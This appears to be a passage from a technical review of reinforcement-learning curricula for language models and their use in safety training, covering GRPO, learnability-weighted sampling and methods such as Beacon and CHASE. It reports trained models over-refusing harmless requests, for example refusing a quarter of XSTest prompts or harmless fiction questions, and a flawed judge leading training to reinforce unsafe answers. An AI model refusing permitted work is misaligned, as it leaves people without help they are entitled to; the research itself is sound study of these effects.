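For small p, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G × p, so it falls about tenfold when p falls tenfold. A curriculum that draws prompts in proportion to their learnability also draws the prompt about ten times less often. The table multiplies the two effects for groups of eight.

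| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Selection weight, relative to p = 0.5 | Mixed groups obtained, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.003% |

Under uniform sampling, the prompt at 0.01 would produce only 8% as many mixed groups as the prompt at 0.5. The curriculum reduces that ratio by a further factor of 25.

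The delay compounds, because a prompt with a low weight gets little training and so keeps its low weight for longer. Suppose training raises p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). With a constant share of the training, a prompt takes 2.2 units of time to climb from p = 0.1 to 0.5, and 4.6 units to climb from 0.01 to 0.5. If its share is proportional to its learnability, and equals the constant share only at p = 0.5, the same climbs take 3.3 and 27 units. The harder prompt then takes about six times as long as it did with a constant share. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the training saved on hard prompts goes back to all prompts in proportion to their weights.

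### Discarding groups after sampling

*DAPO* (2025) describes a method called dynamic sampling. The trainer draws prompts at random, generates a group of answers for each, and discards any group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, continuing until the batch is full. The method treats a group with one correct answer the same as a group with four.

LILO is more likely to discard rare successes. Its PPO experiments selected each batch of 64 questions from a pool of 256. If at least 64 questions in the pool have between two and six correct answers, LILO discards any question with only one correct answer, even though GRPO would have strongly reinforced that answer. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards useful data in this way.

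*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for biasing training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, since with a fixed group size, every rollout has the same outcome in most groups from hard prompts. But uniform sampling with GRPO has the same bias, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have had zero advantages. For the same number of rollouts from the same model, the two methods obtain equally many mixed groups from a hard prompt. Both are limited by the group size. At p = 0.01, a group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of rollouts between prompts so that hard ones can also produce a signal.

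The way training software fills batches can still cause neglect. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, note that the original DAPO code fills each batch first-come, first-served and skips any prompts left over, which can disproportionately remove the rarer types of problem from an unbalanced dataset. In their experiments, dynamic sampling produced the strongest learning signal but did poorly on Chinese mathematics tests, a type of problem that was rare in the training data. They consider the skipped prompts a plausible explanation. A safety dataset with thousands of prompts about weapons and a few dozen about medicine could have the same problem.

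As a model improves, prompts that it always solves become a major source of waste. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 MATH problems, and late in the run about 75% of them drew only correct answers, leaving roughly 3,000 that could still be useful. A curriculum that ranks by learnability then has fewer medium-difficulty prompts to choose from, so it has to select questions that the model answers correctly only once in eight attempts. Like the slow behaviors under a progress-based curriculum, these questions are selected only if the run lasts long enough.

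The trainer can also delay that turn by searching through more candidates for medium prompts. When training accuracy on GSM8K approached 95%, Foster and colleagues could no longer fill their batches with highly learnable questions, so they doubled the pool, and test accuracy rose further. With the larger pool, LILO could also more easily avoid questions the model rarely answered correctly.

### Predicting the success rate before sampling

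Dynamic sampling spends computation on answers that it then discards. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, avoid this cost by predicting each prompt's success rate from earlier results. Their method, MoPPS, represents its uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on a success count α and a failure count β. Both start at 1, which makes every value of p equally likely. After k rollouts with s successes, the counts become:

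new α = λ × α + (1 − λ) + s

new β = λ × β + (1 − λ) + (k − s)

λ controls how long old results matter. At λ = 1 they never fade. For each candidate prompt, the curriculum draws one random value from its beta distribution, then trains on the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5. The random draws give uncertain prompts a chance of selection without any extra rollouts.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH averaged 51.8% across five mathematics tests with MoPPS, 52.0% with dynamic sampling, and 48.6% with uniform sampling. MoPPS and uniform sampling each used 737,000 rollouts, while dynamic sampling used 2.9 million.

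Qu and colleagues also compared target success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a total. Targets of 0.3 and 0.7 both led to lower accuracy and worse predictions of difficulty than 0.5. With a target of 0.7, puzzles that the model always solved dominated the batches, while a target of 0.3 brought in too many that it never solved.

The mixed-group formula cannot fully explain the poor result at 0.3, since prompts with a true success rate of 0.3 still produce mixed groups 94% of the time. Error in the predicted success rates is a likely reason. If the model fails all eight attempts in a prompt's first group, the prompt's beta distribution has α = 1 and β = 9. A random draw from that distribution falls between 0.2 and 0.4 about 12% of the time, but between 0.4 and 0.6 only 1% of the time. Training with the lower target therefore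 returns much more often to prompts that the model has failed every time.

Most of those repeat visits do not improve average accuracy, but they may be the only way to discover that a persistent unsafe behavior has begun to respond to training. The comparison measured overall accuracy on new puzzles and did not separate out the hardest ones, so a target of 0.5 could have been best on average and still have left more of the hardest puzzles unsolved than other targets did.

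Mahrooghi and colleagues predict difficulty from the text of the question instead. A small language model, the selector, reads eight candidate questions and predicts how much the rewards for each would vary. It can therefore rate questions the main model has never tried, which is useful in a dataset of more than 3 million problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for ordinary GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy in about half the steps. But a selector like this can also reject a type of question before the main model has attempted it.

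Targeting an average success rate of 0.5 would be even riskier because, as Mahrooghi and colleagues point out, very easy and very hard questions can average to 0.5. If a model always refuses half of the prompts in a safety category and always complies with the other half, the category has the maximum learnability of 0.25, but none of its prompts can produce a mixed group. The estimates therefore have to be for individual prompts.

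### How a prompt estimated at zero can disappear

Eight failures in eight attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot succeed, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. Some training systems still permanently drop a prompt after such a result. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyze data, samples eight answers per prompt before reinforcement learning begins and keeps only the prompts with an estimated pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance of producing no successes and being dropped.

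A model's success rate on a prompt can also rise after being correctly estimated at zero. In *PRISM* (2026), the training mix deliberately included coding problems on which the model had failed all 16 initial attempts. Their pass rate rose steadily during reinforcement learning. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a task that the base model could not solve in repeated attempts. Several training methods produced no successes on it, but mixing in easier examples enabled the model to learn.

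The model may even improve on a prompt without training on it. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a model briefly on about 3% of a pool of 17,398 mathematics problems, then measured how its success rate changed across the pool. Among the problems with the lowest initial success rates, about 0.15% on average, the half that improved more gained an average of 11 percentage points and the other half gained one. Because the trial run used so few of the problems, most of the gain must have come from training on other problems.

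Sorting by measured improvement partly reflects chance, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on each half. The model trained on the half that had improved more reached a best test accuracy of 43.4%, compared with 33.8% for the other half. Two prompts can therefore have the same near-zero success rate and learnability but respond very differently to training.

A curriculum can miss a rise in a prompt's success rate if it stops measuring the prompt because earlier rollouts all failed. MoPPS updates a prompt's counts only when it selects that prompt. If four of a prompt's first eight rollouts succeed, its sampled success rate has a 47% chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.6. If none succeed, the chance is 1%, and with λ = 1, a second group of eight failures cuts it to about 0.02%. If training on other prompts then raises the true success rate to 0.5, the counts stay the same, and MoPPS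 has almost no chance of selecting the prompt again and detecting the change.

LILO and dynamic sampling mostly avoid this problem because they draw candidates at random at every step. A version of LILO that uses less compute is more prone to it, because it makes two attempts at each question and then allocates further attempts in proportion to estimated learnability. If a question has p = 0.1, the model fails both attempts 81% of the time, and the question gets no more attempts in that step. It can be tried again whenever a later pool includes it.

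In one test, Qu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every prompt before training and never updated the estimates. This version did reasonably well early on, but its accuracy declined later as the estimates stopped matching how difficult the prompts were for the model.

Re-testing dropped prompts adds relatively few rollouts if it is infrequent. Suppose a curriculum trains on 64 prompts per step and has dropped 1,000 others. Testing each dropped prompt once every 100 steps adds ten prompts per step, or 16% more rollouts. If a prompt's success rate has risen to 0.3, one test of eight rollouts has a 94% chance of producing at least one success. That chance is only 55% over ten tests if the rate is still 0.01.

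A sampling floor re-tests prompts as part of training, since any mixed group it finds can be used for an update. Mahrooghi and colleagues' curriculum chose questions at random 20% of the time. They warn that without random choices, the selector gets feedback only on questions it already favors, which can reinforce its mistakes and reduce coverage of questions it underestimates.

Yet random choices barely improved average accuracy in their experiment. Accuracy was 44.3% with no random choices, 44.6% with 20% random choices and 42.4% with 50%, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. The difference between the first two is no larger than typical variation between training runs. A developer who tuned this setting for average accuracy would have little reason to keep the floor, even if it stopped some kinds of question from being neglected.

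McKenzie and colleagues use a more selective safeguard. In their curriculum, the uncertainty about a prompt grows the longer it goes unsampled, so a random draw eventually selects it again. They also group similar prompts in a tree, where results on one prompt change the estimates for the branches above it. If a model started answering some medical questions safely, a tree like this could lead to more training on related questions that it had previously failed. No sampling method was best on all of their tests, and they note that two methods with the same training accuracy may have solved different problems.

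If the true success rate on a prompt is zero, neither re-testing nor a floor will produce a success. When every response in a group is unsafe, safety training must change the training signal as well as the curriculum.

### Harder prompts late in training

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, found that the prompts producing the fastest early gains were not the most useful in the long run. They ranked mathematics problems by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a prompt's wording, then trained one copy of the model on the 20% with the lowest perplexity and another on the 20% with the highest.

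Reward rose faster on the low-perplexity prompts, but their rollouts also became all correct sooner, so more of their groups later had zero advantages. The copy trained on high-perplexity prompts eventually overtook the other on AIME24, a set of competition math problems. A developer who compared the two copies early in training would have chosen the one that later scored lower on AIME24.

Perplexity is only a rough measure of difficulty. Its correlation with the success rate was between −0.17 and −0.23, so both groups must have contained a wide range of success rates. The result casts doubt on using fast early improvement to identify the best prompts, but it does not show that prompts near p = 0 are worth more training than those near 0.5.

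Sun and colleagues responded with a schedule that moves from low-perplexity to high-perplexity prompts and gives more weight to answers the model is uncertain about. On four Qwen models, this used 37% to 63% fewer rollouts than random selection and reached a slightly to moderately higher average accuracy. The schedule moves on to unfamiliar prompts at a fixed pace, whether or not the model is making progress on them. A safety curriculum could use the same approach to guarantee that training later covers behaviors that the model is slow to unlearn.

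### What changes without checkable answers

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics, puzzles and code, where a program can check the answer. The goal is usually a higher average score, and a developer can accept that a model never solves some problems. Foster and colleagues note that learnability does not measure whether a question is worth learning, so a safety trainer would again have to weight behaviors by how dangerous they are.

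Success on training prompts can also be misleading. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. If a model answered training prompts safely 95% of the time, a safety curriculum would largely stop training on them, even if differently worded requests still drew unsafe answers.

Errors in judging answers matter most for prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model gives one safe answer in 1,000, and a judge correctly passes it but also passes 2% of the unsafe ones. The safe rate then appears to be about 2%, and the prompt looks twenty times as learnable as it is. Groups with both passing and failing answers appear 16% of the time instead of 0.8%, so the prompt is less likely to disappear from training. But about 95% of the passing answers are unsafe, and GRPO strongly reinforces a lone passing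 answer, so the curriculum would be training the model to give unsafe answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

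## Safety training on prompts the model always answers unsafely

Prompts that draw no safe answers are common in safety training even without a curriculum. Chen and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, two open families that write out their reasoning before answering. All the prompts were harmful, and each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. About half of the groups of eight answers contained no safe ones, so they gave no training signal.

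That share doesn't show how many prompts have a safe rate of exactly zero. If every prompt had a safe rate of 8%, half of the groups would be entirely unsafe by chance. The share would be the same if the model always answered half of the prompts unsafely and the other half safely. Drawing more rollouts per prompt would produce safe answers to the unsafe groups' prompts only in the first case.

The first of the paper's two theorems follows from the mixed-group formula: mixed groups become rarer as the safe rate on a prompt approaches 0 or 1. Further training tends to make a model's answers more consistent, so GRPO's signal fades both on prompts the model has mastered and on those it always fails.

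A graded reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a group has eight unsafe answers, and a reward model gives four of them a safety score of 0.10 and the other four 0.11. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers were safe and four unsafe. Training would strongly reinforce unsafe answers that are only slightly less bad than the others.

### Why the unsafe answers became more varied

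On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high during training while their semantic entropy rose. Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. The second theorem offers an explanation, which depends on two terms that trainers often add to GRPO: a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers so that it keeps exploring.

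When every advantage is zero, only these two terms still act on the prompt. The theorem assumes that all the answers within the model's reach are unsafe. The best the model can then do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

λ_KL is the weight of the penalty and λ_H is the weight of the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, so α is 0.5 and each probability becomes proportional to its square root. Three unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would end up at about 70%, 22% and 7%. The model's answers become more varied but no safer.

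The theorem assumes that no safe answer is within reach, so it doesn't prove that unsafe behavior persists. If the 1% answer in the example were safe, the same flattening would raise the safe rate to 7% and the chance of a mixed group of eight from 8% to 46%. An entropy bonus can therefore help a model find a rare safe answer.

Flattening can also make refusals rarer, because it favors whichever type of answer has more versions. Suppose a model refuses in one fixed wording 10% of the time and otherwise picks from 900 equally likely unsafe answers. With α at 0.5, refusals would fall to about 1%.

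GRPO doesn't require an entropy bonus. Without one, α is 1 and the remaining penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and so towards its original unsafe behavior on these prompts. The penalty weight of 1 was also unusually high, whereas *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* gives 0.001 as the current standard. The growing variety of unsafe answers may therefore be due as much to these settings as to GRPO.

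### Plain GRPO on four models

Chen and colleagues compared plain GRPO with their own method, Beacon, which changes the training signal. They measured how often each model gave a harmful answer on three test sets, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. They also measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The safety error is the average of these four percentages, so over-refusal has a quarter of the weight.

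| Model | Safety error at start | After GRPO | After Beacon | Over-refusal at start | After GRPO | After Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 1.69% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 1.88% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 16.26% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 6.27% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

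On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO cut harmful answers from 52% to 13% across the three harmful test sets, but the model also began to refuse a quarter of the harmless requests. On Qwen3-4B, the average rate of harmful answers rose only because the rate on StrongREJECT went from 8% to 32%, while the rates on HarmBench and WildJailbreak fell. Qwen3-8B showed no similar jump, so the one on StrongREJECT may be peculiar to one training run.

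Plain GRPO corrected the two DeepSeek models far more than the two Qwen3 models, although the DeepSeek models started with higher rates of harmful answers. This could happen if their safe and unsafe answers were mixed more evenly within each prompt. If a model answers every prompt safely 60% of the time, GRPO gets plenty of groups with both safe and unsafe answers, but it gets none if the model always answers 60% of prompts safely and always answers the rest unsafely. The benchmarks use one answer per prompt, so both models would score about 60% safe.

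### Supplying the safe answer

Beacon's first change is to filter rollouts within each group. It ranks the eight rollouts by advantage, pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, then trains on the three pairs with the widest gaps. If only one answer is safe, its pair has the widest gap, so Beacon always keeps it, whereas LILO might discard the whole prompt. But when all the rewards are equal, every gap is zero, so there are no useful pairs to select.

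For every harmful prompt, Beacon's second change adds a term that raises the probability of a written safe answer, including its reasoning. This term doesn't depend on the rollouts, so it provides a signal each time the prompt comes up, even if all eight rollouts are unsafe.

A simplified model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a single number z determines the safe rate through p = σ(z), where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The push towards safety is the rate at which each training objective rises with z:

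| Objective | Push | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GRPO with very large groups | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability of the safe answer | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The gradient of the expected reward equals the prompt's learnability, so it vanishes as p, the probability of a safe answer, approaches zero, while the gradient from supervised training on a written safe answer is largest there. Real models have billions of parameters, and making one written answer more likely doesn't guarantee that other safe answers become more likely too. Still, the example shows why a prompt can be useless for reinforcement learning but very useful for supervised training.

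The models themselves wrote the answers in Beacon. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) placed an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and to refuse it. It kept the answers that a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, rated safe, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. A model that always answers a prompt unsafely may therefore be capable of refusing it. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not work for models with no earlier safety training.

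Without any reinforcement learning, this supervised training lowered safety error to 5.05% on Qwen3-4B and 4.50% on Qwen3-8B, far below the results of plain GRPO. On the two DeepSeek models, plain GRPO did better than supervised training. Written answers thus helped most on the models that GRPO had corrected least, as one would expect if the Qwen3 models had more prompts with no safe rollouts. Beacon, which combines the two signals, had a lower safety error than either alone on all four models.

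An unsafe rollout can also provide a training signal without a written answer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model answers a harmful prompt as it normally would. A frozen copy with extra safety instructions then computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, mostly at the early tokens that determine whether it complies.

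Lee and colleagues tested a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B, and it reduced the model's safety error from 48.2% to 28.9%. Training on written answers reduced the error to 29.7%, and GRPO reduced it to 37.0%. But Lee and colleagues' method took 37 hours of training, while training on written answers took about three hours, including the time to generate them.

### Which part of Beacon helps the hard prompts

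Chen and colleagues removed parts of Beacon in turn on Qwen3-8B. Besides the filter and the written answers, Beacon has two parts that balance safety against over-refusal. One scores answers to harmful prompts on safety alone, and answers to harmless prompts on usefulness and honesty as well. The other penalizes drift from the original model on harmless prompts only. The last column shows what percentage of rollouts on harmful prompts were safe.

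| Version | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filter and written answers | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.7% |
| Everything except written answers | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| Everything except the filter | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

Adding written answers doubles the share of safe rollouts between the first two rows, but in the third row the share is just as high without them once the other two parts are in place. Scoring harmful prompts on safety alone may explain some of the third row's result, but the experiment never tested either of the other two parts by itself without written answers.

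The safety errors are also hard to interpret. In the second row, over-refusal alone would add 3.6 points to a four-part average, which is more than the entire reported error of 2.36%. The filter only discards two of eight rollouts, yet it appears to cut plain GRPO's error from 15.52% to 5.16%. The table supports the claim that the full method works better than its parts, but it doesn't show which part corrects the prompts the model never answered safely at first.

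The share of groups in which every answer is unsafe during training is a more direct measure. This share generally fell as Chen and colleagues added the filter, then the written answers, then the remaining parts. The filter's contribution is surprising because the filter can't provide a correction when every answer earns the same reward. Any benefit for those prompts must have come from small differences in graded rewards or from training on other prompts.

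Comparisons with other methods on Qwen3-8B give some further evidence that the written answers help. Three methods that adjust GRPO's rewards or advantages without supplying a safe answer had safety errors of 16.1% to 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. Supervised training followed by GRPO reached 12.5%. If its supervised stage used the same answers as *ThinkSafe*, which reached 4.50%, the later GRPO stage undid much of the correction. Beacon avoids this risk by supplying safe answers throughout training. However, DPO also trains on supplied answers and had an error of 17.9%, so having a safe answer in the data isn't enough by itself.

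Llama-Guard-3 both selected the written answers and judged the harmful test sets, which could have favored Beacon. But on Qwen3-8B, the full method had an error rate of 2.1% when judged by GPT-6 and 1.9% when judged by human annotators, so bias in Llama-Guard-3 doesn't explain the result.

### Refusals that appeared without written answers

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO alone can correct a model's unsafe answers to some of these prompts. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on two sets of about 800 harmful prompts. The model already refused the prompts in one set, and the other contained reworded requests chosen because the model had complied with them. Complying earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned 0.55 to 1, depending on the refusal's quality. The trainer sampled six answers per prompt and went through the prompts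 twice.

Nearly all the answers to the reworded requests initially scored 0, so most groups gave almost no training signal. Yet by the end of this stage the model refused 48% of these requests, up from 0%. The 0% partly reflects how the researchers chose the prompts. If they included a prompt after one compliant answer, a prompt that the model refused 20% of the time had an 80% chance of being included. The true starting rate was probably above zero, but that alone can't easily explain a rise to 48%.

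Because the refusals were still inconsistent, Markasserithodi and colleagues added a round of supervised training. They sampled several answers to each reworded request at a high temperature, which makes unusual answers more likely, and kept the best refusal. If no sample was a refusal, another language model wrote one, so this stage could correct the model even on prompts where GRPO had never found a safe answer. The training data also included equal numbers of refusals to the original requests and helpful answers to ordinary requests.

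The final model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it complied with only 44% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. It was especially likely to refuse harmless questions set in games or fiction, which were common settings for the reworded harmful requests. The researchers had left harmless prompts out of the GRPO stage because the model already handled them well. Beacon kept over-refusal near 1% on the Qwen3 models by training on both kinds of prompt and rewarding useful answers to the harmless ones.

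### Rare safe answers and transfer

The refusals in *CHASE* could have come from rare safe answers, transfer between prompts, or both. When only one answer in a group of six is a refusal, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.24, whatever its quality score. A few such groups can change the model considerably.

Suppose the true safe rate on every reworded request was 1%. If that rate didn't change over two passes, about 94 of the 1,600 groups would contain a refusal, and 89% of the requests would never produce one. The refusal rate could then reach 48% only if reinforcing refusals on some requests also made the model refuse others. If the true rate was 5%, about 424 groups would contain a refusal and nearly half of the requests would produce at least one, so direct reinforcement could explain much more of the rise. Measuring each request's starting safe rate with a few hundred samples would show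 which case is closer to the truth.

The over-refusal on XSTest is evidence that refusals spread between prompts, since the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The prompts that the model already refused may also have contributed. On those, GRPO reinforced well-reasoned refusals over curt ones, and the model could have learned to give reasons on the reworded requests too. A training run without the already-refused prompts would test this.

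In mathematics, a model can often solve problems it usually fails if it gets enough attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Reinforce-Ada* solved 26.5% of problems in one attempt, but 81.3% within 256 attempts. Finding these rare successes takes a lot of computation. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a problem with a 1% success rate needs 100 rollouts on average before its group contains both a success and a failure, and 229 for a 90% chance of this. Two passes with six rollouts each provide only 12.

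Transfer depends on which other prompts the training includes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, the model at first never solved the target task, which was to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Adding smaller graphs with five branches of five nodes made the task learnable. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then stop. Graphs with branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could look up the answer. Adding a mixture of all the sizes worked.

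Easy safety prompts could fail to transfer in the same way. If a model learns to refuse openly harmful requests by reacting to a few alarming words, it won't learn to refuse harmful requests that avoid those words. Prompts of intermediate difficulty might teach it to recognize the harmful purpose instead.

A short supervised stage before reinforcement learning can also get the model to produce safe answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) recommends only a few steps at a low learning rate, to keep the model's answers varied. The example answers used in this stage don't have to be perfectly safe.

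### What a learnability-driven curriculum would add

Neither Beacon nor *CHASE* used a curriculum that favors prompts with mixed results, so the missing signal on all-unsafe groups in their experiments comes from GRPO, which compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a method without this limitation. It samples one answer to each of 160 prompts and trains on the ten answers with the highest rewards and the ten with the lowest. An unsafe answer can then produce a signal even if the model always answers that prompt unsafely, but the signal only discourages that answer and doesn't supply a better one.

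A curriculum that dropped such prompts would make the problem worse. Suppose *CHASE* had permanently dropped every reworded request whose first six answers contained no refusal. If each request had a true safe rate of 1%, *CHASE* would have lost 94% of them after one pass, just when training on the others might have started to raise the dropped requests' safe rates.

A curriculum that kept re-estimating learnability could instead have corrected the whole set of unsafe prompts faster than uniform sampling, if refusals spread between similar requests. About half of the prompts in *CHASE* had a safe rate close to 1 and the rest had one close to 0, so learnability would have been highest on the few reworded requests that the model had begun to refuse, and the curriculum would have concentrated training on those. Skipping all-unsafe groups would also have avoided the entropy bonus and the pull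 towards the reference model, which can make the model less safe when there are no advantages to oppose them.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a curriculum of this kind needn't abandon the hardest prompts. They based the number of rollouts for each mathematics problem on the chance of a mixed group multiplied by p(1 − p)², where p is the problem's estimated success rate and p(1 − p)² estimates how much an update would help. This rule gives no rollouts to problems with an estimated success rate of zero, so they added a fallback that gives those problems any leftover budget. Some problems received as many as 93 rollouts.

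After 1,000 training steps, the adaptive rule with the fallback left 3,596 of about 17,900 problems with an estimated success rate of zero. Giving every problem eight rollouts left slightly more, 3,793, for the same total number of rollouts. The model had solved 577 of the 3,596 at least once during training, so some of them were within its ability.

A learnability-driven curriculum skips prompts with p near zero because they produce no signal, but a written safe answer removes that reason by providing a signal on every visit. In the simplified model above, a prompt at p = 0.01 gets about twice as much push from its written answer as a prompt at p = 0.5 if the trainer visits both equally often. If the trainer visits them in proportion to learnability, the prompt at p = 0.01 gets only 8% as much push as the one at p = 0.5. A developer who added written answers to GRPO but kept a learnability-driven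 curriculum would therefore lose most of the answers' benefit on the prompts the model most often answers unsafely.

A progress-based curriculum could avoid this mistake if it measured progress by the probability the model assigns to the written answer. That probability can rise steadily while every sampled answer is still unsafe, so the curriculum would detect that the model was learning from the prompt.

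Lee and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when supervised safety training leaves out hard prompts. They sampled five answers to each prompt without the instruction to refuse, and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being kept, and one it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. Training on the remaining data raised Qwen3-8B's safety error from 19.6% to 21.3%, while the version with the instruction reduced it to 4.5%.

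Unlike a learnability-driven curriculum, that filter also removes most prompts of medium difficulty. The two versions were trained on different answers too, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole gap. But the result is consistent with the concern that training mainly on prompts the model already handles well does little to improve its answers to the rest.

Even methods that look for hard prompts can leave out those the model always answers unsafely. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) excludes any prompt that gets no safe answer in 64 rollouts, because it uses a safe rollout as the training target.

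*DT-Guard* (2026) trains a classifier to label text as safe or unsafe, and it keeps the examples the classifier always gets wrong but trains on them differently. After a first stage of training, it samples three predictions for each example. If all three are correct, it skips the example. If one or two are correct, it builds preference pairs from the right and wrong predictions. If none is correct, it trains on a written explanation of the right answer. Three samples are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and an example with a true rate of 0.3 has a 34% chance of showing no correct predictions. *DT-Guard* would then give that example an explanation it might not have needed, whereas a curriculum that drops failed prompts would stop training on it.

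## Math problems that stay unlearned despite correct samples

Larger groups and written answers help when a model almost never produces a good answer to a prompt. But a model can sometimes produce good answers, get rewarded for them, and still not improve. The main evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Chen, He and Zhao trained three small open models this way and tracked the math problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time.

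The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easier levels of MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the harder levels, and Qwen2.5-3B on about 36,000 problems from a larger collection called DeepScaleR. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards. They called a hard problem *unlearnable* if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time by the end, when accuracy on separate validation problems had stopped rising. They estimated this final rate from 32 answers. A *learnable* problem is a hard one on which the model did improve, a usage unrelated to learnability in the sense of p(1 − p).

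Each model was trained three times, and a problem counted as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table gives percentages of the hard problems.

| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | No correct rollout in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

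Between 41% and 54% of the problems that fell consistently into one of the first two groups were unlearnable. The researchers acknowledge that the 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It applies to the final success rate, not to the change, so a problem that went from 1% to 8% would count as unlearnable despite an eightfold improvement.

### Remedies that did not work

Chen, He and Zhao tested whether a shortage of correct answers explains why some problems stay unlearned. They sampled 32 answers to each problem, then trained on exactly one correct and seven incorrect ones, reusing an old correct answer if the model had found no new one. Giving every problem the same mixture slowed progress on the learnable problems, but the unlearnable ones still did not improve.

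They also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts per problem. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 64 has a 96% chance of containing both correct and incorrect samples, up from 34% for a group of eight. The average reward still did not rise meaningfully over many passes. This experiment is the most informative one for curricula because no other problems were competing for the training budget, so neglect cannot explain the result.

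Supervised training did no better. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 800 correct answers, of which 200 were for unlearnable problems, 200 for learnable ones and 400 for easy ones. Training on these answers improved the small model on the learnable and easy problems, but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones. A model may likewise fail to learn from a written safe answer, even though the answer guarantees a training signal on every visit.

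Two other possible causes, clipping and the KL penalty, do not seem to explain why these problems stay unlearned. Clipping limits how much an update can change a token's probability, and the KL penalty discourages changes that move the model away from its reference version. Both could suppress correct answers to which the model assigns low probability. But the initial model assigned about the same probability to correct answers on unlearnable problems as on other problems, and clipping affected all groups about equally. Loosening the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty made no difference.

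The researchers then tried to teach the missing skills through other problems. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 wrote five similar problems and a set of subproblems whose answers together would solve the original. The model learned the subproblems even faster than it had learned the original learnable problems, but its success rate on the unlearnable ones rose only slightly after 60 steps. By then, the share of validation problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts had been falling for some time, so the gain was probably memorization.

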